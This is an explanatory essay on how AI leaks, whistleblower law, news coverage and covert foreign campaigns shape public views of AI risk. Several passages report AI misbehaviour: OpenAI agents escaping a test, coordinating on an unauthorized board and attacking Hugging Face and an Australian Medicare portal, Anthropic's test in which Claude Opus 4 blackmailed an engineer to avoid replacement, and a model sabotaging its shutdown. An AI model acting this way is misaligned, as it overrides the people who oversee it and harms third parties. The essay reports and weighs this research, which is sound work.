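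Outside investigators then examined the incident, which rarely happens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on August 26, alongside reports by OpenAI and the research group Redwood. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored.

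OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies that month, but Axios reported that the agency's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had broken into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and an Australian inquiry followed. Because the Australian government ran the system, it had a more direct claim to answers from an American laboratory than governments had after the Mythos leak, when the danger was what a model might do.

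### LaMDA, 2022

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post in June 2022 that LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, was sentient. He had been testing whether it would produce hateful language. He published a transcript, edited together from several conversations, in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. Google had already put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and it dismissed him in July. The company said its experts had reviewed his claims and found the evidence against them.

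The story received worldwide coverage, and most AI researchers who commented rejected Lemoine's claim that the chatbot was sentient. They pointed out that a program trained on enormous amounts of human writing will produce fluent sentences about fear whether or not it feels any. Lemoine risked and lost his job, which suggests that he was sincere. Congress took no visible action, and a sentient chatbot would not have violated any agency's rules.

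### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who spoke | What backed the claim | Identifiable victim | First outside reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos, 2026 | Researchers and Fortune, after an accident | Draft announcement, which Anthropic confirmed | None | Investors, the next day |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reuters, from an undisclosed source | Internal rules, which Meta confirmed | Thongbue Wongbandue, in a related story | A senator, the next day |
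| LLaMA, 2023 | An anonymous forum user | The weights themselves | None | Programmers, within days; senators, after three months |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Technical reports, one by METR | Hugging Face and Medicare | AI evaluators and politicians |
| LaMDA, 2022 | A named engineer | Edited transcript | None | Journalists and researchers |

Documents helped, but some could prove more than others. Meta's rules were themselves the misconduct, so confirming that they were genuine settled most of the argument. Confirming that Anthropic had written the leaked draft did not make its prediction about hacking any more certain. Lemoine's transcript accurately recorded LaMDA's output, but it could not support his conclusion about what LaMDA felt.

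Officials also seem more likely to act when there are victims, although they acted without any in the Mythos case. Bank regulators worry about attacks that have not happened yet, because preventing them is part of their job. Victims' families matter more to a senator who wants to hold a hearing.

Officials also responded faster when they already had authority and an interest in the subject. Hawley appears in three of the five cases, over four years and under two presidents. Existing law let the Commerce Department use export controls against Anthropic and let the Federal Trade Commission demand answers from Meta. This may explain more than the drama of the revelation does, since the LaMDA story was dramatic too. Five famous cases are weak evidence for any general rule, though. The comparison leaves out leaks that no journalist noticed, which may have involved better documents.

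### Is a leak more believable than an announcement?

People have good reason to trust some leaks more than official statements. A company chooses what to announce, so damaging information it tried to keep private is less likely to be spin. Meta's chatbot rules are a good example, since nobody at Meta would have written them to impress the public.

Anthropic had written the leaked Mythos draft for publication, so readers who thought they were seeing a private admission were reading an unreleased press statement. The leak changed when people read the warning, but not Anthropic's motives for writing it.

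The share prices do not settle the matter either. Investors sold cybersecurity stocks after the leak, but they were also hearing of the model for the first time, and Anthropic had confirmed its existence the night before. Announcing the same information that day might have had the same effect. The bank meeting points the other way, since Bessent and Powell held it on the day of the announcement. They also had better information than the public in both cases.

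A proper test would give two groups of readers the same text and tell only one group that it had leaked. The five cases cannot replace that experiment because the leaks and announcements contained different claims about different companies. Lemoine's story does show that experts won't necessarily believe a claim just because someone broke a company's rules to make it.

### The charge that alarm is marketing

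Critics have long suspected that AI companies describe their products as dangerous to make them sound powerful. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The suspicion returned with Anthropic's Mythos model. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected to the alarm around the model, including a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman that called it a stunning advance. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* thought the model's abilities mattered, but some did not accept the most alarming claims.

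Anthropic did have something to sell. The leaked files included plans to show European chief executives unreleased Claude features at the manor retreat. The Glasswing announcement gave partners up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent the model and $125 for every million it produced. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States must keep a decisive lead in AI, a policy that would serve its own interests as an American AI company. By June, businesses around the world were clamoring for access, the Washington Post reported.

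Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims, whatever its motive for making them. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that programmers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the description. When Anthropic releases a full description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company had written that text by April 7. A match does not show that thousands of the flaws were serious. Outsiders could check their seriousness only as the details came out.

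The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain the damage to Anthropic's business. Anthropic kept its best model from most paying customers, and two months later the government restricted a related model because it considered it dangerous. Anthropic then argued the reverse of what it had implied in April, stressing that the reported abilities were ordinary and that many cheaper models shared them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, complained that the government had given Fable "the death penalty" for a speeding ticket. Anthropic's two positions are compatible, because it believed its safeguards kept the dangerous abilities out of Fable 5, but by advertising the danger of its models, it gave regulators a reason to believe they were dangerous.

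OpenAI's disclosures are harder to explain as advertising. Few customers would want software that breaks out of a test and attacks another company, and a Senate investigation followed the disclosures. Someone who believes every warning is a sales pitch could still say that the episode made OpenAI's agents look formidable, but an explanation that fits successes and embarrassments equally well does not help much in judging either. It is more useful to ask whether anyone without a stake in the company examined the evidence, as METR did in the Hugging Face case.

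### Whistleblower protection

Much of the important evidence about AI companies is inside them, so the law on leaks affects what the public can learn. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of other laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud. A federal rule also forbids companies to stop employees from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's employment agreements broke this rule. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

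Whistleblower laws are a poor fit for AI because many of the risks that worry employees involve nothing illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued this in an open letter in June 2024. They asked companies not to punish employees for criticism about risk, and to let employees go public if no adequate anonymous channel existed. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, a provision OpenAI then dropped.

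California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the report is true but does not have to prove it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

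The protection is narrow in three ways. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and salespeople. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, so the act does not protect someone who calls a reporter.

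The European Union gives more protection to people who go to the press. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, can usually protect them only if they first reported the breach and saw no proper response. But someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger can go straight to a journalist.

US Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend federal protection to employees who report security vulnerabilities or dangers in AI systems, even if no law has been broken.

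California's act would have done little for the people behind the leaks described here. Lemoine's claim about a chatbot's feelings involved no catastrophic risk, and he took it to a newspaper. Whoever gave Reuters the Meta rules exposed harm to children, which could be grave without meeting the threshold of 50 casualties in one incident. A Meta employee with the same document today would still have to choose between an official channel that might not cover the complaint and a reporter whose story could get a senator's attention by the next morning.

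## How does news coverage make a risk seem larger or smaller?

Very few people read Meta's chatbot rules or Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Most of those who formed an opinion were reacting to a news story or to a friend's account of one. Researchers worked out much of what they know about this kind of retelling decades ago, when they were concerned with nuclear power and toxic waste. Three of their ideas often come up in arguments about AI.

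### Social amplification

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern. Drawing on communications theory, it compares scientists, public agencies, journalists, activists and groups of friends to stations that receive a signal, strengthen some parts, drop others and send on a new message. Each station filters the information, draws conclusions using mental shortcuts, attaches values to them and checks the result with peers. People then decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.

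Four features of news coverage most affect how large a risk seems. A high volume of coverage can raise alarm even if it is accurate and balanced, because reassurance seldom cancels out fear. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic details make the hazard memorable, and symbols such as a mushroom cloud add associations from other subjects.

People also judge an event by what it implies about the future. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little lasting disturbance because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident suggests that worse could follow. The effects then spread beyond those directly involved. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first. Then worldwide consumption of the cheese from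 all producers fell by more than a quarter.

Applied to AI, the framework predicts that a public dispute between famous researchers about human extinction will increase worry, whichever of them is right. It also predicts that trouble at one company will hurt others, and that distrust of chatbots will spread to data centers. The last prediction has fit the evidence poorly so far, since opposition to data centers grew in 2026 without a matching change in views of AI.

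The main criticism of the social amplification of risk framework is that the word "amplification" suggests there was a correct estimate of the risk to begin with, most obviously the experts'. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, objected in 1988 that the framework invited officials to treat public concern as noise to suppress.

Kasperson and colleagues tried to preempt this criticism. They denied that there is a "true" risk and a "distorted" one, and thought amplification could correct experts who count only deaths and injuries. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, probably killed nobody through radiation, yet it devastated the plant's owner. Still, the puzzle they began with depends on experts calling a risk minor, and Kasperson (2012) described it the same way 24 years later in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*. The critics seem right that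 the framework needs a baseline whenever someone uses it to claim that the public overreacted, though it can describe how a message changed without one.

With AI, the baseline risk is in dispute. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5 percent, and more than a third put it at 10 percent or higher. Nobody can check these guesses against a record of past accidents, so whether the media have exaggerated the danger depends on whose estimate is used for comparison.

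Experts also filter information before any journalist sees it. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency responded to public worry about the pesticide ethylene dibromide in food and groundwater by concentrating on those two routes of exposure. It knew leaded gasoline was another significant source, but the public heard little about that. AI companies make a similar choice when they decide which dangers to test for and report on.

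### Dread and unfamiliarity

Death counts are a poor guide to which hazards frighten people. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while a panel of experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. The other groups could estimate deaths fairly well when asked, but they judged risk by other factors.

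Slovic and his collaborators had people rate hazards on many qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the harm is delayed. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, and most of the ratings fell into two groups. One was dread, which combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Dread predicted people's judgments better than unfamiliarity did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

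An AI system that escapes human control would score high on both scales. A voice-cloning scam is much less dreadful, even if it costs someone their savings. Slovic's findings therefore predict that people will worry more about loss of control than its record of harm would justify. Surveys only partly support this prediction, since many people say they worry about loss of control but also about jobs and privacy.

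The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the dread model looks stronger than it is because researchers often analyzed group averages, which hide how much individuals differ. The model's two scales explain far less about what any one person thinks. Slovic's expert panel had only 15 members, and in 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the studies comparing experts with the public and found weak evidence for a consistent difference.

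Dread also affects what people pass on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave volunteers balanced information about either a dreaded subject or a milder one and had them relay it along a chain. The messages became more negative the further they traveled, especially on the dreaded subject. Showing people the original information again did not undo the bias, although people who knew more about the subject were less affected. A balanced article about AI could therefore become frightening as people retell it, even if no reporter or troll distorts it.

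### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how this habit can help an alarming belief spread through a group and reinforce itself. Some people adopt the belief because they have little information of their own and assume that whoever voiced it knows something (an informational cascade). Others go along with it to avoid disapproval, whatever they think privately (a reputational cascade). As more people express the belief, it becomes easier to recall and harder to contradict.

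Their example is a resident of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a chemical dump. When the story breaks, she thinks the press is overreacting, and she can find neighbors and editorials that agree. As weeks pass, she finds fewer of them and begins to wonder whether she has missed something. Eventually she joins in the alarm, so the remaining skeptics find even fewer people who agree with them.

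"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" calls people who start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs." Such a person might give selected information to a friendly journalist and then to a member of Congress, and later testify at a hearing that member holds. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that concern will jump suddenly after a vivid event and that more people will agree in public than in private.

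In *Availability Cascades*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has helped fund Leading the Future, called Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important he had encountered in 20 years. He placed above it a quotation from H. L. Mencken about politicians frightening the public with imaginary hobgoblins. People who share his view of AI regulation can use the paper to explain the backlash. But Kuran and Sunstein listed companies among the entrepreneurs, such as those that publicize freakish damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. They thought most campaigners believed what they said, and that cascades often did good by alerting people to a neglected problem. A cascade can also play down a serious danger by silencing people who worry about it. Calling the alarm about AI a cascade describes how it spread but doesn't show whether it is justified.

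Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues raised a more basic objection to Sunstein's work on risk. They argued that people fit their beliefs about danger to their cultural values, so the same news can push groups in opposite directions. The parties' reversal on AI since 2023 looks more like this effect than like a single national cascade. It could still be two smaller cascades, which Kuran and Sunstein's theory allows, but a theory that fits both patterns is hard to test.

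### How negative is the coverage?

For *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), Piper and Pearman collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles from the same organizations that were mainly about other things. Two AI models labeled each article as positive, neutral or negative and summed up its moral in a sentence. In the North American articles, the morals leaned toward words such as risk, greed, exploitation and skepticism, and away from progress and cooperation.

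| Share of articles labeled negative | About AI | Mainly about other things |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

American and Canadian journalists covered AI more negatively than journalists elsewhere, but less negatively than they covered other subjects. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral about AI. Adjusting for negative tone shrank that gap to 5.0 points, but the adjustment may remove too much, since an article can be negative because its author is worried about AI. The comparison with other subjects is therefore the stronger evidence. The two AI models often chose different keywords for the same articles. English-language papers in China and the Middle East are written largely for foreigners, so they may not reflect what local readers see.

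Coverage of AI may have become more negative since 2024. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets in the first half of 2026. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*, signs of trust in AI in the coverage fell from 35 to 26 percent in a year, while public trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 percent. CARMA sells media analysis to companies and uses its own measure of how much trust an article shows. Still, if readers simply absorbed the tone of the news, one would expect public trust to have fallen too.

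Ipsos' *AI has a PR problem with Americans* reports that 38 percent of respondents called the AI news they saw mostly favorable, down from 44 percent a year earlier. The poll can't show whether the news changed or its readers did, because people who dislike AI may remember bad stories better.

### Does it change minds?

Experiments can answer this more directly because researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. Warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which was higher throughout. This is good evidence against critics'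 long-standing claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, at least for readers who have just seen a headline.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that talk of extinction fails to mobilize people, who avoid thinking about death and don't see their own lives in the story. They concluded that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health work better, and supported this with a test on 1,063 respondents. They work for advocacy and campaign organizations and were looking for messages that would move people to act, so their work is closer to market research than to a neutral study. It is also an example of what Kuran and Sunstein's entrepreneurs do.

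The largest reported shift came from a live event, a public talk and two-sided discussion about AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterward. The starting median was far above what most surveys find, which suggests that the event attracted people who were already worried. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less, as in the experiment with chains of messages.

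A small amount of news has much less effect. In an experiment published in 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed people one sentence about AI, with or without pictures. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who saw no message, 59 percent after a hopeful one and 55 percent after a warning that AI could end humanity. A year of coverage exposes people to far more than one sentence, but readers of real news also see opposing messages and can skip stories.

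### The blackmail test

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model on May 22, 2025, with a system card, a report of more than 100 pages on how the company had tested it. A short passage described an experiment in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Testers gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to expose the affair, and did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable.

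In the same passage, Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or acceptance. When the model had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision makers. The 84 percent rate therefore applied to one extreme situation and was weak evidence of how often a customer would meet such behavior.

TechCrunch's headline that day was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline." The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed." Both articles explained that the setting was fictional, but neither headline did. The present tense also made a test result sound like regular behavior, and TechCrunch's "engineers" sounded like Anthropic's own. Later in its article, the BBC quoted Aengus Lynch, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote on X that the company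 saw blackmail in all the leading models, an important qualification missing from headlines about one company's product.

On June 1 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion article by Judd Rosenblatt, who runs a company that does AI safety research, under the headline "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control." He told readers that the emails were fictitious, but he presented the test and a report that an OpenAI model had sabotaged its own shutdown as evidence of a general trend.

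Anthropic published a longer study on June 20, with Lynch as lead author. It tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 percent of the time. The researchers wrote that they knew of no such case in real use.

Five days later the test reached Congress, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark testified before the House committee on competition with China. He told members that nobody would want an AI that occasionally tried to blackmail people designing its own successor, so the country needed safety work to win the race. His account left out the fictional company, the affair, the two options and the 84 percent figure. Clark used the test to support a policy Anthropic favored, though he also made the behavior sound rarer than the headlines had.

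In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require federal testing of advanced AI, including for loss of control and for "scheming" against human operators. Several laboratories had already published findings about deceptive models, so the blackmail test was at most one influence on the bill. The CBS program *60 Minutes* retold the blackmail story in November and mentioned that Anthropic had since changed its training and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. Most people who had seen the original headlines probably never learned this.

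Critics said the test was closer to theater than measurement. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the fictional company was so contrived that a language model would recognize a story in which blackmail was the obvious next scene. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared work on AI scheming more generally to the 1970s studies of apes that supposedly learned language, which relied on striking anecdotes and weak controls and described the animals in human terms.

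Anthropic's defenders compared the test to a car crash test, which is staged and doesn't show how often cars hit walls, but does show engineers what happens when one does. The June study also offers some evidence against the charge of play-acting. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was in a test. If it had been playing along with a story, one would expect the opposite result. This doesn't settle the matter, because a model's stated belief may not drive its behavior.

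The critics mainly objected to the interpretation of the test, and the defenders mostly defended running it, so both can be largely right. The episode's effect on public opinion is less clear, but Pew's figures on concern about AI have been steady, which makes a lasting national effect unlikely.

### Feeds and paid creators

Unlike a newspaper editor, who chose the blackmail story for a whole audience under the paper's name and could be asked for a correction, a social media feed selects posts for each user, mostly by predicting what that person will click, share or answer. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those the same people would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts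 the algorithm picked for them. The 2025 study covers politics in general on one platform, and X has since changed its system, so it supports only an educated guess about AI. If the blackmail headline made people angry or afraid, a feed of this kind would have shown it to more people than the careful article underneath.

Advocacy groups pay some online creators to cover AI risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, has run a program that funds people who make videos and podcasts about AI's dangers. On the other side of the debate, Wired reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, was paying influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. Newspapers also depend on advertisers, but they usually keep advertisers away from reporters, whereas a sponsored creator both takes the money and delivers the message.

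Kasperson and colleagues noted that people believe a statement more readily when they hear it from several sources, and in an informational cascade people treat each new voice as evidence. A viewer who hears the same warning from 10 creators will reasonably assume that 10 people reached it separately. If one sponsor paid them all, the viewer has in effect heard from one source. Disclosure helps, but only viewers who see the labels and notice the common sponsor can correct for this. The creators may still believe every word, since sponsors tend to look for people who already agree with them.

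### When coverage damps concern

Kasperson and colleagues called the opposite of amplification "attenuation", and their examples included smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, yet it rarely makes the news. The deaths come decades after exposure, there is no single event to report, and there is no company to blame because the gas is natural. Radon is invisible and radioactive, which ought to make it frightening, but people are exposed to it in their own homes, where they feel safe.

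Governments can deliberately reduce concern about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes Carolijn van Noort's 2024 content analysis of Chinese state-aligned media. She found that the coverage was consistently proud and optimistic about AI and almost never discussed its risks. In most international surveys, Chinese respondents are also far more optimistic about AI than Americans. The coverage may be one reason, but decades of rapid economic growth may be another, and some people may be reluctant to criticize a national priority to a pollster.

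*Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American newspapers, found their AI coverage cautious overall but more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. A reporter who interviews only the company can make a risk look smaller, even if the story includes everything the company said.

Secrecy can prevent coverage altogether. Until late 2022, when The Dalles, Oregon, gave up its lawsuit to keep Google's water use secret, residents had suspicions but no figures. Records released afterward showed that Google's data centers had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total water use and nearly three times what the company had used five years earlier.

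## Who has covertly amplified opposition to AI, and how?

Investigators have publicly documented one covert campaign against American data centers. OpenAI traced it to China in June 2026, and X probably found more of it in August. Most of the other foreign activity was open, had a different target or was done for money. State media in China, Russia and Iran criticized American data centers under their own names, a Russian group invented stories about a data center in Armenia, and spammers posted many pictures of angry farmers on Facebook.

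### Data Center Bandwagon

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity it called "Data Center Bandwagon." The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English and Chinese. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so they connected through virtual private networks. They probably belonged to the social media team of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had uploaded a report on influencing public opinion and setting up accounts that platforms would not detect. The report is good evidence of their purpose.

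The team asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the auctions that PJM uses to secure power supplies, based on a real regional newspaper's coverage. It also asked for short comments arguing that ordinary households were paying for the electricity that data centers use. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the results on X with links to genuine news articles. According to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, other posts warned that data centers could overload the grid and cause blackouts. The team does not seem to have known its audience well. Its hashtags included #capacityauction, which few angry customers would search for, and #datacentersuccess, which sounds favorable to data centers.

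*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that monitors online threats for clients, describes a comic strip made to look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. OpenAI's account differs. It mentions only that the strips drew on a newspaper's reporting, which is much less deceptive than forging its work.

The same people also targeted critics of the Chinese government abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. Posing as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, they planned messages urging a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube channel to talk about America's "dark side." This mixture suggests a contractor with several assignments, including data centers.

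The plans in their work reports were more ambitious than their posts. One was to set up Facebook accounts for invented but believable people with daily lives, have the accounts interact with one another, buy advertisements and keep spare accounts in case Facebook removed some. OpenAI did not report finding any such advertisements, and the data center posts it showed were on X.

OpenAI did not name the company or its clients, or say how many accounts it banned or how many posts it found. It is also unclear who chose the subject. A provincial government may have ordered posts about data centers, or the contractor may have picked a popular topic to impress a client. OpenAI thought the operators were testing arguments against the infrastructure behind America's lead in AI.

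HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) dates the activity to late 2025 and early 2026. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that the operation had not created the debate it tried to join. The Chinese Embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the research and rejected what it called groundless attacks on China.

### Tech and Tariffs

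OpenAI called another group of accounts, which probably originated in China, "Tech and Tariffs". The users asked ChatGPT for cartoons and short comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate world technology. They told it to draw President Trump but never Xi Jinping, China's leader, and asked for text in Italian, Japanese and, for readers in Taiwan, Traditional Chinese. AI was one of several topics, along with rare earths and 5G phone networks. The users also requested antisemitic comments in Chinese.

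One user called the accounts a "water army," a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood websites with comments. Others asked ChatGPT to assess the risks of protests, petitions and crowds in Shanghai. OpenAI's investigators thought this sounded like the work of China's public security system, but they could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

The investigators also linked this group to posts attacking OpenAI. From late 2025, a set of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and damaged their lives. OpenAI called the claims entirely false. None of these posts seems to have been written with ChatGPT, so the evidence for the link is how the accounts behaved on X. They reposted material from "Tech and Tariffs," and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all new, with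 few or no followers, and X had suspended them before OpenAI reached its conclusion.

This link is weaker than the one between the cartoons and the people who requested them, which OpenAI could see in its own records. OpenAI was also investigating an attack on its own reputation. Outsiders can check whether newly created accounts were repeating the same complaint, but they cannot easily check whether anyone's data had leaked.

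OpenAI bases its case for a political motive partly on timing. The data theft posts appeared after Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and after the Chinese Communist Party made AI a priority of its next five-year plan. This evidence is circumstantial, since trade disputes and party plans are almost always in the news. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content spreads.

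### X's 200,000 accounts

X announced on August 27 that its safety team had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted about AI and energy. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* quotes X's statement that those accounts had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate," which describes a possible effect, not an observed one.

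X published a few sample posts but no list of accounts. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* points out that the samples included the same illustrations OpenAI had published in June. The two companies therefore probably found parts of the same operation rather than two separate campaigns.

X did not reveal what the other 199,800 accounts were posting, how many people saw posts from the 200, or why it suspected China. Walker reported that it was unclear what X would do about the accounts, although the company said it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or AI was just one theme of a much larger spam network. The range of work that OpenAI saw makes the spam network more plausible.

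Outside researchers once had better access to data on covert networks. In October 2022, Twitter (now X) gave researchers the posts of six fake networks that had targeted the midterm elections, and they published their analysis within a week. DiResta worked on it at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since closed, so she has reason to prefer the old arrangement. Still, nobody outside X can fully answer her questions without the data. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, has reconstructed some of the accounts' activity.

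### Spamouflage

Chinese operators were already posing as Americans before data centers became a political issue. The pro-China network that researchers call Spamouflage has used thousands of accounts on more than 50 platforms and websites since at least 2017, according to Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024).

Spamouflage was active again before the 2026 midterms. *The #Americans*, an October 30 report by Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks, identified three sets of accounts on X. In one set, four accounts promoted a supposed conservative with 14,700 followers. Another centered on a Philippine culture account with more than 200,000 followers, which began posting about American politics after its original owner sold it or lost control of it. The three sets mainly spread doubts about American elections and democracy. Graphika's key findings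 do not include posts about data centers, and OpenAI did not identify "Data Center Bandwagon" as part of Spamouflage.

Linvill doubts that data centers matter much to Beijing. He said in News Times' *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026) that most Chinese operations try to silence critics living in the West or target neighbors such as Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. In the Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), he called Spamouflage "famously bad at mimicking real Americans."

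VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* summarizes research by the national security contractor Two Six Technologies, which found that competition over AI became a stronger theme among pro-China accounts in 2025 and 2026. That finding doesn't contradict Linvill's, because accounts can boast about Chinese AI without mentioning American data centers.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI tools have improved such operations. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* argues that Russian and Chinese operators are using AI to stand out from poor content online. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that AI had made several operations, including Spamouflage, faster and larger, but that their quality remained low. "Data Center Bandwagon" seems closer to Graphika's description. ChatGPT supplied readable comments and custom cartoons, but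 hardly anyone responded to them.

### State media and invented news

In July 2026, Alethea reported that Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media had mentioned data centers about 700 times between January and June, or roughly four times a day. That is probably a tiny share of what those outlets published. Some of the mentions may have been neutral news, because Alethea describes them in one place as part of a push against data centers and in another simply as mentions of data centers.

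The Russian channel RT ran a segment on local communities fighting data centers and portrayed the construction boom as a bubble. A Chinese outlet published a satellite image of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, and warned in English that AI threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being. Iranian agencies linked data centers to pollution and the military, and claimed that Israeli companies were involved.

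None of this was covert in the sense of using a fake identity, such as posing as a Marylander. Alethea also counts Portal Kombat, a Russian-linked network of hundreds of websites, among the overt outlets, but readers are less likely to recognize one of its sites as Russian than RT. It classes the pro-Kremlin Telegram channel Rybar as covert, although Rybar criticized American data centers under its own name. Readers might not know that the channel has links to a Russian industrial conglomerate under American sanctions.

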